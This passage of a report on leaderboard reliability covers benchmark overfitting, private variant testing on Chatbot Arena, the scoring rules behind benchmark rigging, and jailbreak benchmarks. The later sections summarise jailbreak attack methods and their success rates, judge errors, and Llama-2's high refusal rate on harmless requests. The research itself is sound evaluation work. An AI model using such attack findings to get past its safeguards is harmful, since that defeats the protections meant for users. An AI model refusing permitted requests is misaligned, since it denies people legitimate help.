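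Attack designers may also be overfitting. Croce and colleagues note that new attacks have mostly been tested on the same two well-known defences. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images. Croce and colleagues recommend testing attacks on many models because they worry that some attacks have become overfitted to those two defences.

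### The best of 27 models

As mentioned earlier, the best of 27 equally good models can score about one point too high by luck alone. The exact gain depends on how similar the models are. Suppose all 27 have a true robust accuracy of 70% and their developers test them on 10,000 images. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) = 0.0046

or 0.46 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the best score would be about 0.9 points too high.

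That assumes independent errors, but all 27 models face the same images. If any two of them agree on a share a of the n images, the best score exceeds the average of the 27 by about

2.0 × √[(1 − a) / (2n)]

Only images on which models disagree can separate their scores. The table gives this excess for several levels of agreement and the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models.

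| Agreement (%) | Expected excess of the best of 27 (points) | Margin of error for a difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 58 (independent errors) | 0.9 | ±1.3 |
| 85 | 0.5 | ±0.8 |
| 90 | 0.4 | ±0.6 |
| 97.5 | 0.2 | ±0.3 |

The gaps between the five best scores in RobustBench's main table are 0.61, 1.51, 0.52 and 0.38 points. If errors were independent, publishing the best of 27 would raise a score by more than three of these four gaps. At 90% agreement, the gain would exceed only the smallest gap, and at 97.5% it would exceed none of them.

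Nobody seems to have published agreement figures for robust models under attack. Agreement is probably high among the leaders, since most use variants of adversarial training and the second-ranked model is a modified copy of the first. RobustBench's organisers could measure it from the saved results for each image.

AutoAttack's randomness hardly matters by comparison. When Croce and colleagues repeated the full test with four random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was less than 0.02 points for each of four models.

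### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and vote on the answers, has no shared test images to limit the role of luck. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Each model faces different prompts, opponents and voters, so the errors of two variants are closer to independent than they would be on CIFAR-10.

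Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Google, like Meta, had tested unreleased variants privately. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and Meta had 27, while academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

To measure the effect of luck, researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 17. But a company that published only the higher rating would have gained several places without improving its model. With errors of that size, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Votes collected after its release would gradually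 correct the rating.

They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Part of this gap may be a real difference in quality. If so, a company that picks the higher-scoring version gets a model that voters do prefer, and only part of its gain is illusory. This is still unfair to rivals without private testing, who have to choose a version without knowing how voters would rate it.

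The same problem affects their simulations, in which the variants differ in true strength. The simulated gain is also uncertain, because the paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

### Unequal data and the 112% gain

Companies that serve their own models to the site can also collect every prompt those models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. One reason for the difference is that the site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

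Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps a model. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps, with Chatbot Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mixture. They then tested all three on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts selected from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

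| Arena data in training (%) | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The widely quoted gain of 112% is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26.4 percentage points. The models trained on Arena data did slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena.

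The experiment shows that the data can help a great deal on prompts of the same kind, but not how much any company gained on the real leaderboard. It used one training run per mixture and a language model as the judge. MMLU tests something quite different from writing good answers to open questions, so MMLU scores can't rule out that the gain carried over to other chat tasks.

Part of the benefit may come from repeated questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they collected in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so an open stream of user questions is not entirely new each month.

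Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the investigation because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. They asked the organisers about it in November 2024. The next month the organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling rates, but Singh and colleagues say the disparities continued.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that 205 of the 243 models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Bradley–Terry ratings depend on comparisons between models, so removing one model can shift the ratings of the others, especially if users' questions change over time. Removing a model from RobustBench doesn't affect the other scores, because each depends only on that model's own results.

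### How much evidence supports a rank?

Outsiders usually cannot find out how many variants a company tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate the largest number of hidden attempts for which a published lead would still be statistically significant. They base the calculation on z, the lead divided by its standard error. The result depends on how strongly the hidden models' scores correlate, so they report it as a curve over possible correlations.

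In their illustrative cases, 27 correlated attempts require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. At the 5% level, the required z rises from 1.64 for a single attempt to between about 2.3 and 2.8.

The significance of the 0.61-point gap at the top of RobustBench, for example, depends on how often the two models agree. If they agree on 90% of images, the standard error of the gap is 0.32 points and z is 1.9, so the lead would pass the ordinary test but not one that allows for 27 attempts. At 97.5% agreement, z would be 3.9 and the lead would pass both.

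Yang and Chen audited 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. The higher-ranked model's lead was statistically significant in only three pairs, even assuming that nobody had tested hidden variants. The median z was 0.17. With 395 models in one table, most neighbours were too close to separate, so hidden testing matters only for the few leads large enough to be statistically significant.

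They also found that agreement on individual questions can be misleading when a leaderboard averages several tests. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 over all the questions but only 0.46 for the average score. A mathematics test contributed 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the random variation in the average, and the models agreed much less on that test. A robustness leaderboard that averages over datasets of different sizes would need to calculate the correlation from the final score.

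In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest change in the votes that would alter a ranking. On a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing five or reversing three was enough to change the model in first place. Changing the top model on a set of votes on web development tasks took 179 removals or 12 reversals.

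These votes were carefully chosen, whereas 30 random changes hardly affected the overall order. The numbers are small mostly because the top two models were nearly tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the new order to be statistically clear, they needed 13 times as many changes on average.

The leads on RobustBench are also small when counted in test images. The top two models would swap places if the leader failed on 62 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. An outsider could cause this by submitting an attack that succeeds against the leader on those images.

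### Which remedies would work?

Limits on submissions are the most common remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting that they question whether limits make results more reliable. Limits are also impossible to enforce when developers can run the test themselves. They make more sense on Chatbot Arena, where only the site can collect votes. Singh and colleagues suggest a published limit there, such as three variants per company at a time.

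Rounding has to be coarse to have any effect. Blum and Hardt calculate that Kaggle's five decimal places do nothing to stop their attack, and that rounding starts to matter at about 1/√n, or one percentage point for 10,000 items. Rounded to the nearest point, RobustBench's top five scores would be 74, 73, 72, 71 and 71. This would discourage readers from taking small differences seriously, but it would also make 73.49 and 73.51 look a full point apart.

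A better option for RobustBench would be to treat models as tied unless a paired test, which compares them image by image, finds a clear difference. The organisers have the checkpoints they need for this. The main drawback is that the first model may tie with the second, and the second with the third, while the first is clearly better than the third.

A hidden test set is also feasible, because submitters already hand over their checkpoints. It would remove the benefit of private selection on the public images, because the winner's luck on those images would not carry over to the hidden ones. The new images would not have to match CIFAR-10's difficulty exactly, as long as every model was tested on the same ones.

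The computing time depends mainly on how many images the organisers use. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, retesting all 98 defences on 10,000 images would take about 48 days on a single processor, though the largest models would take longer. Using 2,000 images would cut this to about ten days, but if two models agreed on 90% of the images, the margin of error for the difference between them would be 1.4 points, which is too large to separate the leaders.

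If developers could submit repeatedly to the hidden test, its scores would also start to leak information about it, and the Ladder would then be useful to the organisers. Replacing the images every year or so would limit the damage, but the old models would have to be retested each time.

Complete logs would reduce selective reporting the most where the organisers control all testing. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every variant's score permanently. A similar log on RobustBench would miss developers' private tests. The organisers could ask submitters how many models they had tried, but could not check the answers. Yang and Chen's curve is more practical there because it shows how many hidden attempts a lead could withstand, without relying on anyone to report them.

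## HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard: how the scoring rule affects gaming

Developers can also raise a score deliberately by training on the tasks that count towards it. How many tasks they need to train on depends partly on the rule that combines the task scores into one ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared four such rules on results from two language model leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Neither set of results involves attacks, but a robustness leaderboard has to combine scores for several attacks in much the same way.

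### Training on a task as bribing a voter

Gordienko and colleagues treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters, the models are candidates, and each task ranks the models by their scores. Training a model on a task's questions has the same effect as bribing a voter, because it moves the model up that task's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order relative to one another.

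Researchers who study elections call this problem "shift bribery". In the version that fits benchmarks, tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. The briber pays a fixed price per voter, however far the favoured candidate moves up that voter's ranking. Similarly, the developer looks for the set of tasks that takes the least total effort to game and still puts the model in first place overall.

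Gordienko and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard under two closely related rules, Borda count and mean win rate, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The result gives a leaderboard little practical protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and real leaderboards may be much easier. The researchers found the exact minimum for every model in their data, and all their computations took about two hours on a laptop. A developer who does not care about cost can also skip the problem and train on every task. For tasks of equal cost, a fast approximate method never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one.

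### The fewest tasks needed for first place

Their measure of robustness, k, is the smallest number of tasks a developer must train on to bring a given model to first place, counting ties as first. A higher k means that the leaderboard is harder to game. They calculated it for four rules:

- The mean ranks models by their average score.
- The median ranks them by their middle score, or the higher of the two middle scores if the number of tasks is even.
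- Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. To come first, a model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.
- Mean win rate takes the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, and averages these shares over the tasks.

Under the mean, the best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. With m tasks and possible gains G₁, G₂ and so on, largest first,

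k = smallest number for which G₁ + … + G_k ≥ m × (leader's average − model's average)

For example, a model that averages 70% on ten tasks needs 100 more points in total to catch a leader that averages 80%. If it could gain 60 points on its worst task and 45 on the next, training on those two would be enough.

Gordienko and colleagues assume that a model gets a perfect score on every task it trains on and that its other scores do not change. They tested 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median k for all the models and for the quarter with the highest average scores.

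| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 6.5 (11%) | 13 (54%) | 9 (38%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9.5 (17%) | 12 (50%) | 10 (42%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 18 (32%) | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 21 (37%) | 22 (92%) | 18 (75%) |

The figures are near 50% because a model that comes first on half of the tasks cannot lose under pairwise majority, and a perfect score on half of them is enough under the median. Neither rule can therefore require more than 29 subjects on MMLU or 12 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard. Under pairwise majority, the typical model needs that maximum on both benchmarks.

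Mean win rate is harder to game because first place on a task is worth little more than a high place. Suppose the leader beats 95% of the models on each of 24 tasks and a mid-table model beats 50%. If training on a task moves the mid-table model into first place, it finishes 5 points ahead of the leader there, but it remains 45 points behind on each untrained task. Training on 22 tasks is enough to overtake the leader, because the model is 110 points ahead on those and 90 behind on the other two, but training on 21 would leave it 105 points ahead and 135 behind.

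When models are ranked by their mean score, a perfect score on one task can exceed the leader's by enough to make up for lower scores on others. Suppose the leader scores 70% on every task and another model scores 50%. If the second model is trained to a perfect score on some tasks, it beats the leader by 30 points on each of those and trails by 20 on each of the rest, so training on ten of the 24 tasks is enough to overtake the leader.

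This advantage depends on the assumption that training produces a perfect score. If training raised the model's score only to 75%, the model would have to be trained on 20 tasks under the mean. Under mean win rate it would still need 22, provided that 75% was the best score on each trained task. The assumption therefore exaggerates how much easier the mean is to game. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that it favours the developer, and that training on leaked questions may in practice raise scores only partly and lower them on other tasks.

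The results for the strongest models matter most, since their developers have the best chance of reaching first place. Among the top quarter of models on MMLU, the advantage of mean win rate over pairwise majority shrinks from 15.5 subjects to three, although this group has only six models. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of all models that could reach first place with at most five tasks is 0.49% under mean win rate, 0.33% under pairwise majority and 0.98% under the mean. Mean win rate is therefore not clearly the safest rule for models already very close to the top.

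### Adding a model can reorder the others

HELM's organisers originally chose mean win rate for a different reason. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain in *HELM Lite* that their tasks use different measures of accuracy, which makes an average of the scores hard to interpret. The drawback, they note, is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table.

That dependence can change the order of models whose own results stay the same. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Three models compete at first, and then a fourth joins:

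| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 is added, models 1 and 2 tie for first place with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. Afterwards, model 2 leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16 (the paper mistakenly gives 17, which does not affect the order), even though the relative order of models 1, 2 and 3 is unchanged on every task.

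Model 4 ranks directly below model 2 on all nine tasks, as a slightly worse copy of model 2 would. A developer could therefore win under mean win rate by submitting a weakened copy of its own model, without training on any task. The fewest-tasks measure does not count this kind of gaming.

Pairwise majority avoids the problem, because the comparison between two models ignores all the others. But it produces no winner on the same example, because model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

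Rankings on real leaderboards can also depend on which models are included. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that removing one low-ranked model from an early version of HELM could change the leader. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential of 64 models from one set of Chatbot Arena votes, 28 of the others changed rank, one by ten places.

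### Arrow's theorem and diverse tasks

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule based on rankings has some flaw of this sort. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, no rule that uses only the models' ranks on each task can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the overall order by itself.
- If every task puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
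- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings, with three or more models.

Mean win rate breaks the third condition, and pairwise majority breaks the fourth.

The theorem's problem may not arise in every actual benchmark, since real results may never take the forms that cause it. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) look for patterns that rule out circular majorities. In one such pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it.

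A test of this on HELM's MMLU results used measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters, instead of tasks. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the pattern held for all 57 subjects. But 51 of the 57 subjects had at least one circular majority among three models. In the separate study of rigging, where the tasks were the voters, one model on each benchmark beat every other by a majority, so no circle affected first place.

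Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, and adding a model to a ranking by mean score never changes the order of the others. But a task with widely spread scores can dominate the average. To measure this, Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They searched for the combination of these changes that altered the overall ranking most.

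For benchmarks that use win rates, they instead took the top fifth of the models and searched the remaining four-fifths for the models that, when added, most changed the order of the top fifth. They compared both kinds of sensitivity with diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

More diverse benchmarks were generally less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could swap places was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and one of its models could move by 86% of the length of the table. For SuperGLUE, which has eight similar language tasks, the figures were 0.13 and 33%. Individual benchmarks don't always follow this pattern. GLUE, an earlier collection of language tasks, had a diversity of only 0.16,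 but a model could move by 72%.

A leaderboard with both norm-limited attacks and attacks that move pixels is diverse in this sense, because a defence can do very well on one kind and very badly on the other. Its ranking will probably be sensitive to how much weight each attack gets. MultiRobustBench at least avoids the problem of added models, because it divides each accuracy by that of a fixed reference network, so adding a defence cannot change the order of the existing ones.

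In 2025 HELM's organisers switched to the mean for a new benchmark, HELM Capabilities. According to Gordienko and colleagues' study of rigging, the organisers wanted scores that did not depend on the other models and were less sensitive to small differences. The change made the ranking more stable but probably easier to game by training. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards have accepted no new evaluations since June 1, 2026.

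### Counting attacks instead of tasks

The fewest-tasks measure can also count the attacks a defence must train on to come first. The example below uses the three invented defences from the discussion of user-selected attacks. Defence A matches the reference score of 100 on both pixel norms but scores 10 on StAdv and 25 on elastic attacks. B scores 35 on elastic attacks and 65 on the other three. C scores 30 on both norms and 90 on StAdv and elastic attacks. We assume that training on an attack raises a defence's score on it to 100 and changes nothing else. The table gives the resulting count for each defence.

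| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst case | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If A trains on StAdv, its average rises from 58.75 to 81.25, well above C's 60. Under the worst-case rule, A still ranks below B because its score of 25 on elastic attacks is lower than B's minimum of 35, so A has to train on both attacks to pass B.

To take first place under the worst-case rule, a defence generally has to train on every attack where it scores below the highest worst-case score among its rivals. This is demanding if the defence has many weaknesses, but a defence with only one can take first place by fixing it. On MultiRobustBench, the best worst-case score in 2023 was 3.30, so a rival would have needed to train only on the attacks where its own ratio was below 3.30.

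Mean win rate would be a poor choice here, although it did best in the study of rigging. Defence A beats both rivals on the two norms and loses to both on the other two attacks, C does the reverse, and B always comes second, so all three tie. The rule ignores how badly A fails on StAdv, which would matter to someone choosing a defence. It would also let a developer gain by submitting weakened copies of a defence.

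### Is training on a scored attack gaming or progress?

The comparison with bribery is weaker for attacks than for test questions. A model trained on MMLU's questions can memorise the answers, which don't help it with other questions. In adversarial training, the developer normally runs the attack on training images, and the leaderboard runs it on different ones. A better score against StAdv can therefore mean that the model withstands StAdv on new images.

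Gordienko and colleagues mention a practice closer to this, "training on the test task", but their bribery model does not cover it. Developers who do this use their knowledge of the kind of task but none of the test questions.

Training on one attack also affects scores on other attacks, sometimes improving them, although the model of bribery assumes it has no such effect. C needs to train on two attacks under the worst-case rule only because the calculation treats ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as unrelated, but training on one norm might raise both scores above 35.

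Further training on StAdv can also do harm. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, it cost the model about a third of its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. Suppose A lost the same proportion on both norms. If its StAdv score rose to 100, its average would be about 64, enough for first place. But with a StAdv score of only 65, its average would be about 55, lower than before the training.

Training on an attack may also achieve very little, as Dai and colleagues found when they added elastic attacks to their training. A developer therefore cannot count on training to improve its result on a chosen attack, although the bribery model assumes it can.

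Whether a gain is overfitting depends on what the leaderboard is meant to measure. RobustBench's main table covers ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255, so training on such changes is the obvious way to improve. The gain is real if it holds against every method of searching for those changes, but it is overfitting if the model has learned to resist only one method, as happened with the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks.

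When a leaderboard uses nine attack types to represent attacks in general, its ranking is meant to reflect general robustness. A defence trained on all nine could rise to the top and be no better against a tenth. This would be progress for a user who faces only those nine, but the higher rank would be misleading as evidence of general robustness.

### What held-out attacks would show

Organisers could separate these cases with held-out attacks, which they leave out of the ranking and do not announce in advance. They would need two kinds: new search methods within a scored threat model, and entirely new types of change. Comparing a defence before and after its developers trained on the scored attacks could give these results:

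| Scored attacks | New search method, same threat model | New type of change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | Broad improvement |
| Better | Better | No change | Real but narrow improvement |
| Better | Better | Worse | Narrow improvement at the expense of other robustness |
| Better | No change | No change | Overfitting to the scored search method |

The case in the third row has already occurred in an experiment by Kang and colleagues. Training with a larger ℓ∞ budget improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks but lowered the average score against six other attacks.

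Conclusions about robustness to unseen attacks can depend on which attacks are held out. Dai and colleagues' model trained only on ℓ2 changes held up well under a JPEG attack but failed almost completely under StAdv. Organisers who held out only the JPEG attack would have concluded that the model's robustness carried over well. Organisers need to hold out several types of attack, including some that differ greatly from the scored ones.

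Organisers also need a reference network trained on each new type of attack, so they can tell whether a defence is weak or the attack defeats every network. A held-out attack, like a hidden test set, becomes less useful if developers can submit repeatedly and see the results. Organisers could show the held-out results only occasionally, then publish the attack so others can check it, and replace it with a new one.

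## HarmBench and JailbreakBench: the same design problems for language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help it would normally refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Jailbreak leaderboards, like those for image classifiers, require organisers to decide which attacks to score, how to combine the results and how to stop developers from fitting their models to the test. These decisions are harder for language models because text has no natural perturbation size, nobody can list all the attacks, and someone has to judge whether an attack worked.

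### What changes with a language model

For an image, ε limits how much an attacker may change. Text has no accepted equivalent, since one added word can transform a request and a long addition can leave it much the same. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the attacker's task as finding any prompt P for which

JUDGE(model's answer to P, harmful goal) = true

They set no limit on the prompt's length, so there is no robustness curve to plot against ε.

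The nearest substitute is the attacker's effort. Chao and colleagues record the number of queries an attack makes. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks four leading models by the cost of reliably getting each one to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Cost is easier to interpret than a query count, but any published cost is an upper limit, because a cheaper, untried attack may exist.

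The judge causes a different problem. An image has a known label, so anyone can verify that an attack made a classifier fail. With a language model, a person or, usually, another model has to decide whether the answer is harmful. A judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, so the measured success rate may be too high as well as too low. RobustBench can safely keep the lowest accuracy that any valid attack produces, but a jailbreak leaderboard that kept the highest success rate might be selecting for judge errors.

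### HarmBench: one procedure for 18 attacks

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers, so the published success rates could not be compared. Changing only the maximum answer length could change the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this limit at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model pick the most likely token at each step, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

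HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours: 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 with background material and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They used a fine-tuned language model to judge whether an attack had succeeded, except for copyrighted text, which they detected with a separate program.

An attack succeeds if the model clearly attempts what the request asks, even if the result is poor, such as malicious code that doesn't run. This separates whether a model complies from how capable it is, but the success rate then doesn't measure how much the output would help an attacker.

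HarmBench reports a success rate for each attack on each model, so users can compare several models under the same attack or several attacks on the same model. It ranks models by their average success rate across the attacks. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though no attack worked on all of them. Within a family of models, larger versions were no more robust than smaller ones.

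Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model against one gradient-based attack. That attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 models. But both Llama 2 models ranked higher on average, because the new model had improved less against attacks unlike the one used in its training. Image defences trained on a single norm have the same weakness.

An average over several safety tests can hide poor jailbreak resistance. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) retrieved results from HELM's safety leaderboard in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 out of 1 over five tests but scored only 0.65 on HarmBench.

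Developers may tune on 100 of HarmBench's behaviours but not on the other 410. All 510 are public, so this rule depends on developers' honesty.

### JailbreakBench: a public record of each attack

Several of RobustBench's organisers worked on JailbreakBench, and its leaderboard runs on RobustBench's code. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. The organisers fix the models' settings and the judge but let entrants choose their attacks, because they expect the best attack to vary by defence. Entries link to a repository of the prompts, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, so outsiders can check claimed successes. Users can filter the table by model, defence or the attacker's level of access.

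Chao and colleagues report these success rates, in per cent. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another language model | 69 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| Gradient-based search | 80 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Popular hand-written template | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Template with random search | 89 | 90 | 93 | 78 |
| Average | 82 | 23 | 53 | 29 |
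| Highest | 90 | 90 | 93 | 78 |

Llama-2 is the most robust on average, but GPT-4 is the most robust in the worst case. Without the last attack, Llama-2 would have looked almost unbreakable. The comparison with the GPT models is not quite fair, because the gradient-based search needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran it on Vicuna and reused the resulting prompts on the GPT models.

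Llama-2 also refuses many harmless requests. JailbreakBench includes 100 of these, on the same topics as the harmful ones, and Llama-2 refused more than 60%, while Vicuna refused 9%. This refusal rate has the same role as clean accuracy on RobustBench, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect robustness score. The organisers flag entries that refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests, which is a very lenient limit.

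Chao and colleagues tested defences only with prompts that had worked on the undefended model. The strongest defence reduced the success rate of the last attack on Llama-2 from 90% to 25%, but they warn that such figures are only a lower bound on what a tailored attack could achieve. Adaptive evaluations have shown that published defences for language models can be much weaker than they first appear. In one case Talluri cites, a stronger attack raised the success rate from 2% to 50%.

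### How reliable are the judges?

Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 answers, using the majority view of three experts as the correct label. Their chosen judge, a version of Llama 3, agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the answers. HarmBench's judge agreed on 78.3%, and a simple rule that looks for certain phrases agreed on 56%. Submitters may not use the official judge in their attacks or defences, because they could otherwise optimise for its mistakes.

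*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, reports much worse results. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench behaviours, and collected 6,642 human labels. Raters scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The paper counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones. The percentages beside these counts are swapped, but the paper also reports that low scores were the most common, which fits the counts.

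The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. Accuracy was often close to chance (50%) and depended on both the attack and the model. On answers to unaltered harmful requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. For one model, one judge scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

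These figures probably understate how well judges do on a complete set of answers. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But the result still matters for leaderboards, because the success rate counts the answers that a judge marks as harmful.

False alarms especially favour attacks that make many attempts. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 per request, and an attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, independently of the others, 1,000 harmless answers would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each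 attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

Combining judges did not help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Their average score did not clearly follow the human ratings, and on several behaviours they were almost unanimous but wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on answers that all the other judges had misclassified.

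The researchers propose two new test sets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 behaviours that judges classify best, which raises the judges' average accuracy from 57% (given as 53% elsewhere in the paper) to 70%. That is still low, and it may be lower on new answers, because the researchers chose the behaviours using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. A test with only easily judged behaviours could also miss subtler harms, such as propaganda. JudgeStressTest, intended for testing new judges, contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly.

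### How judge errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose a leaderboard ranks two models by their average over two attacks, with lower success rates being better. One attack produces ordinary answers, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful ones. The other produces disguised answers, and the judge misses 50%. In both cases it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers. If t is the true success rate, then

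measured rate = t × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − t) × false alarm rate

With invented true rates, the results in per cent are:

| Attack | Model A, true | Model A, measured | Model B, true | Model B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 40 | 39 | 20 | 22 |
| Disguised answers | 10 | 9.5 | 40 | 23 |
| Average | 25 | 24.3 | 30 | 22.5 |

Model A is more robust on average, but the leaderboard ranks B first. Each one-point increase in the true success rate raises the measured rate by 0.85 points under the first attack but only 0.45 under the second, so because of the judge, the second attack in effect counts about half as much as the first.

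A miss rate of 50% is plausible, since the six judges in Chao and colleagues' comparison missed between 5.5% and 60.9% of the harmful answers. More test prompts would not correct the ranking, and a separate bar for each attack would still hide most of B's weakness. Organisers would need people to label a random sample of answers from each attack, including answers the judge marked as safe.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

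MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps more of its benchmark secret. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes this general safety benchmark, which has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm. The organisers split the prompts at random into a practice set for developers and a confidential official set for grading. They also keep reserve prompts to replace official ones and check for overfitting. The models that make up the judge are secret too, so that developers cannot use them as a filter to get a perfect score.

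Grades run from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, and the other grades depend on a reference system, which is one of the best small open models. A system with at most half the reference's unsafe rate is Very Good, and one with at least three times the reference's rate is Poor. A system can therefore drop a grade if the reference improves. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

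Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, added a jailbreak measure called the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presented the first full version a year later. The table compares it with MLCommons' text results for the 2025 draft.

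| | v0.5, October 2025 | v1.0, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Prompts before attacks | 1,200 | 264 |
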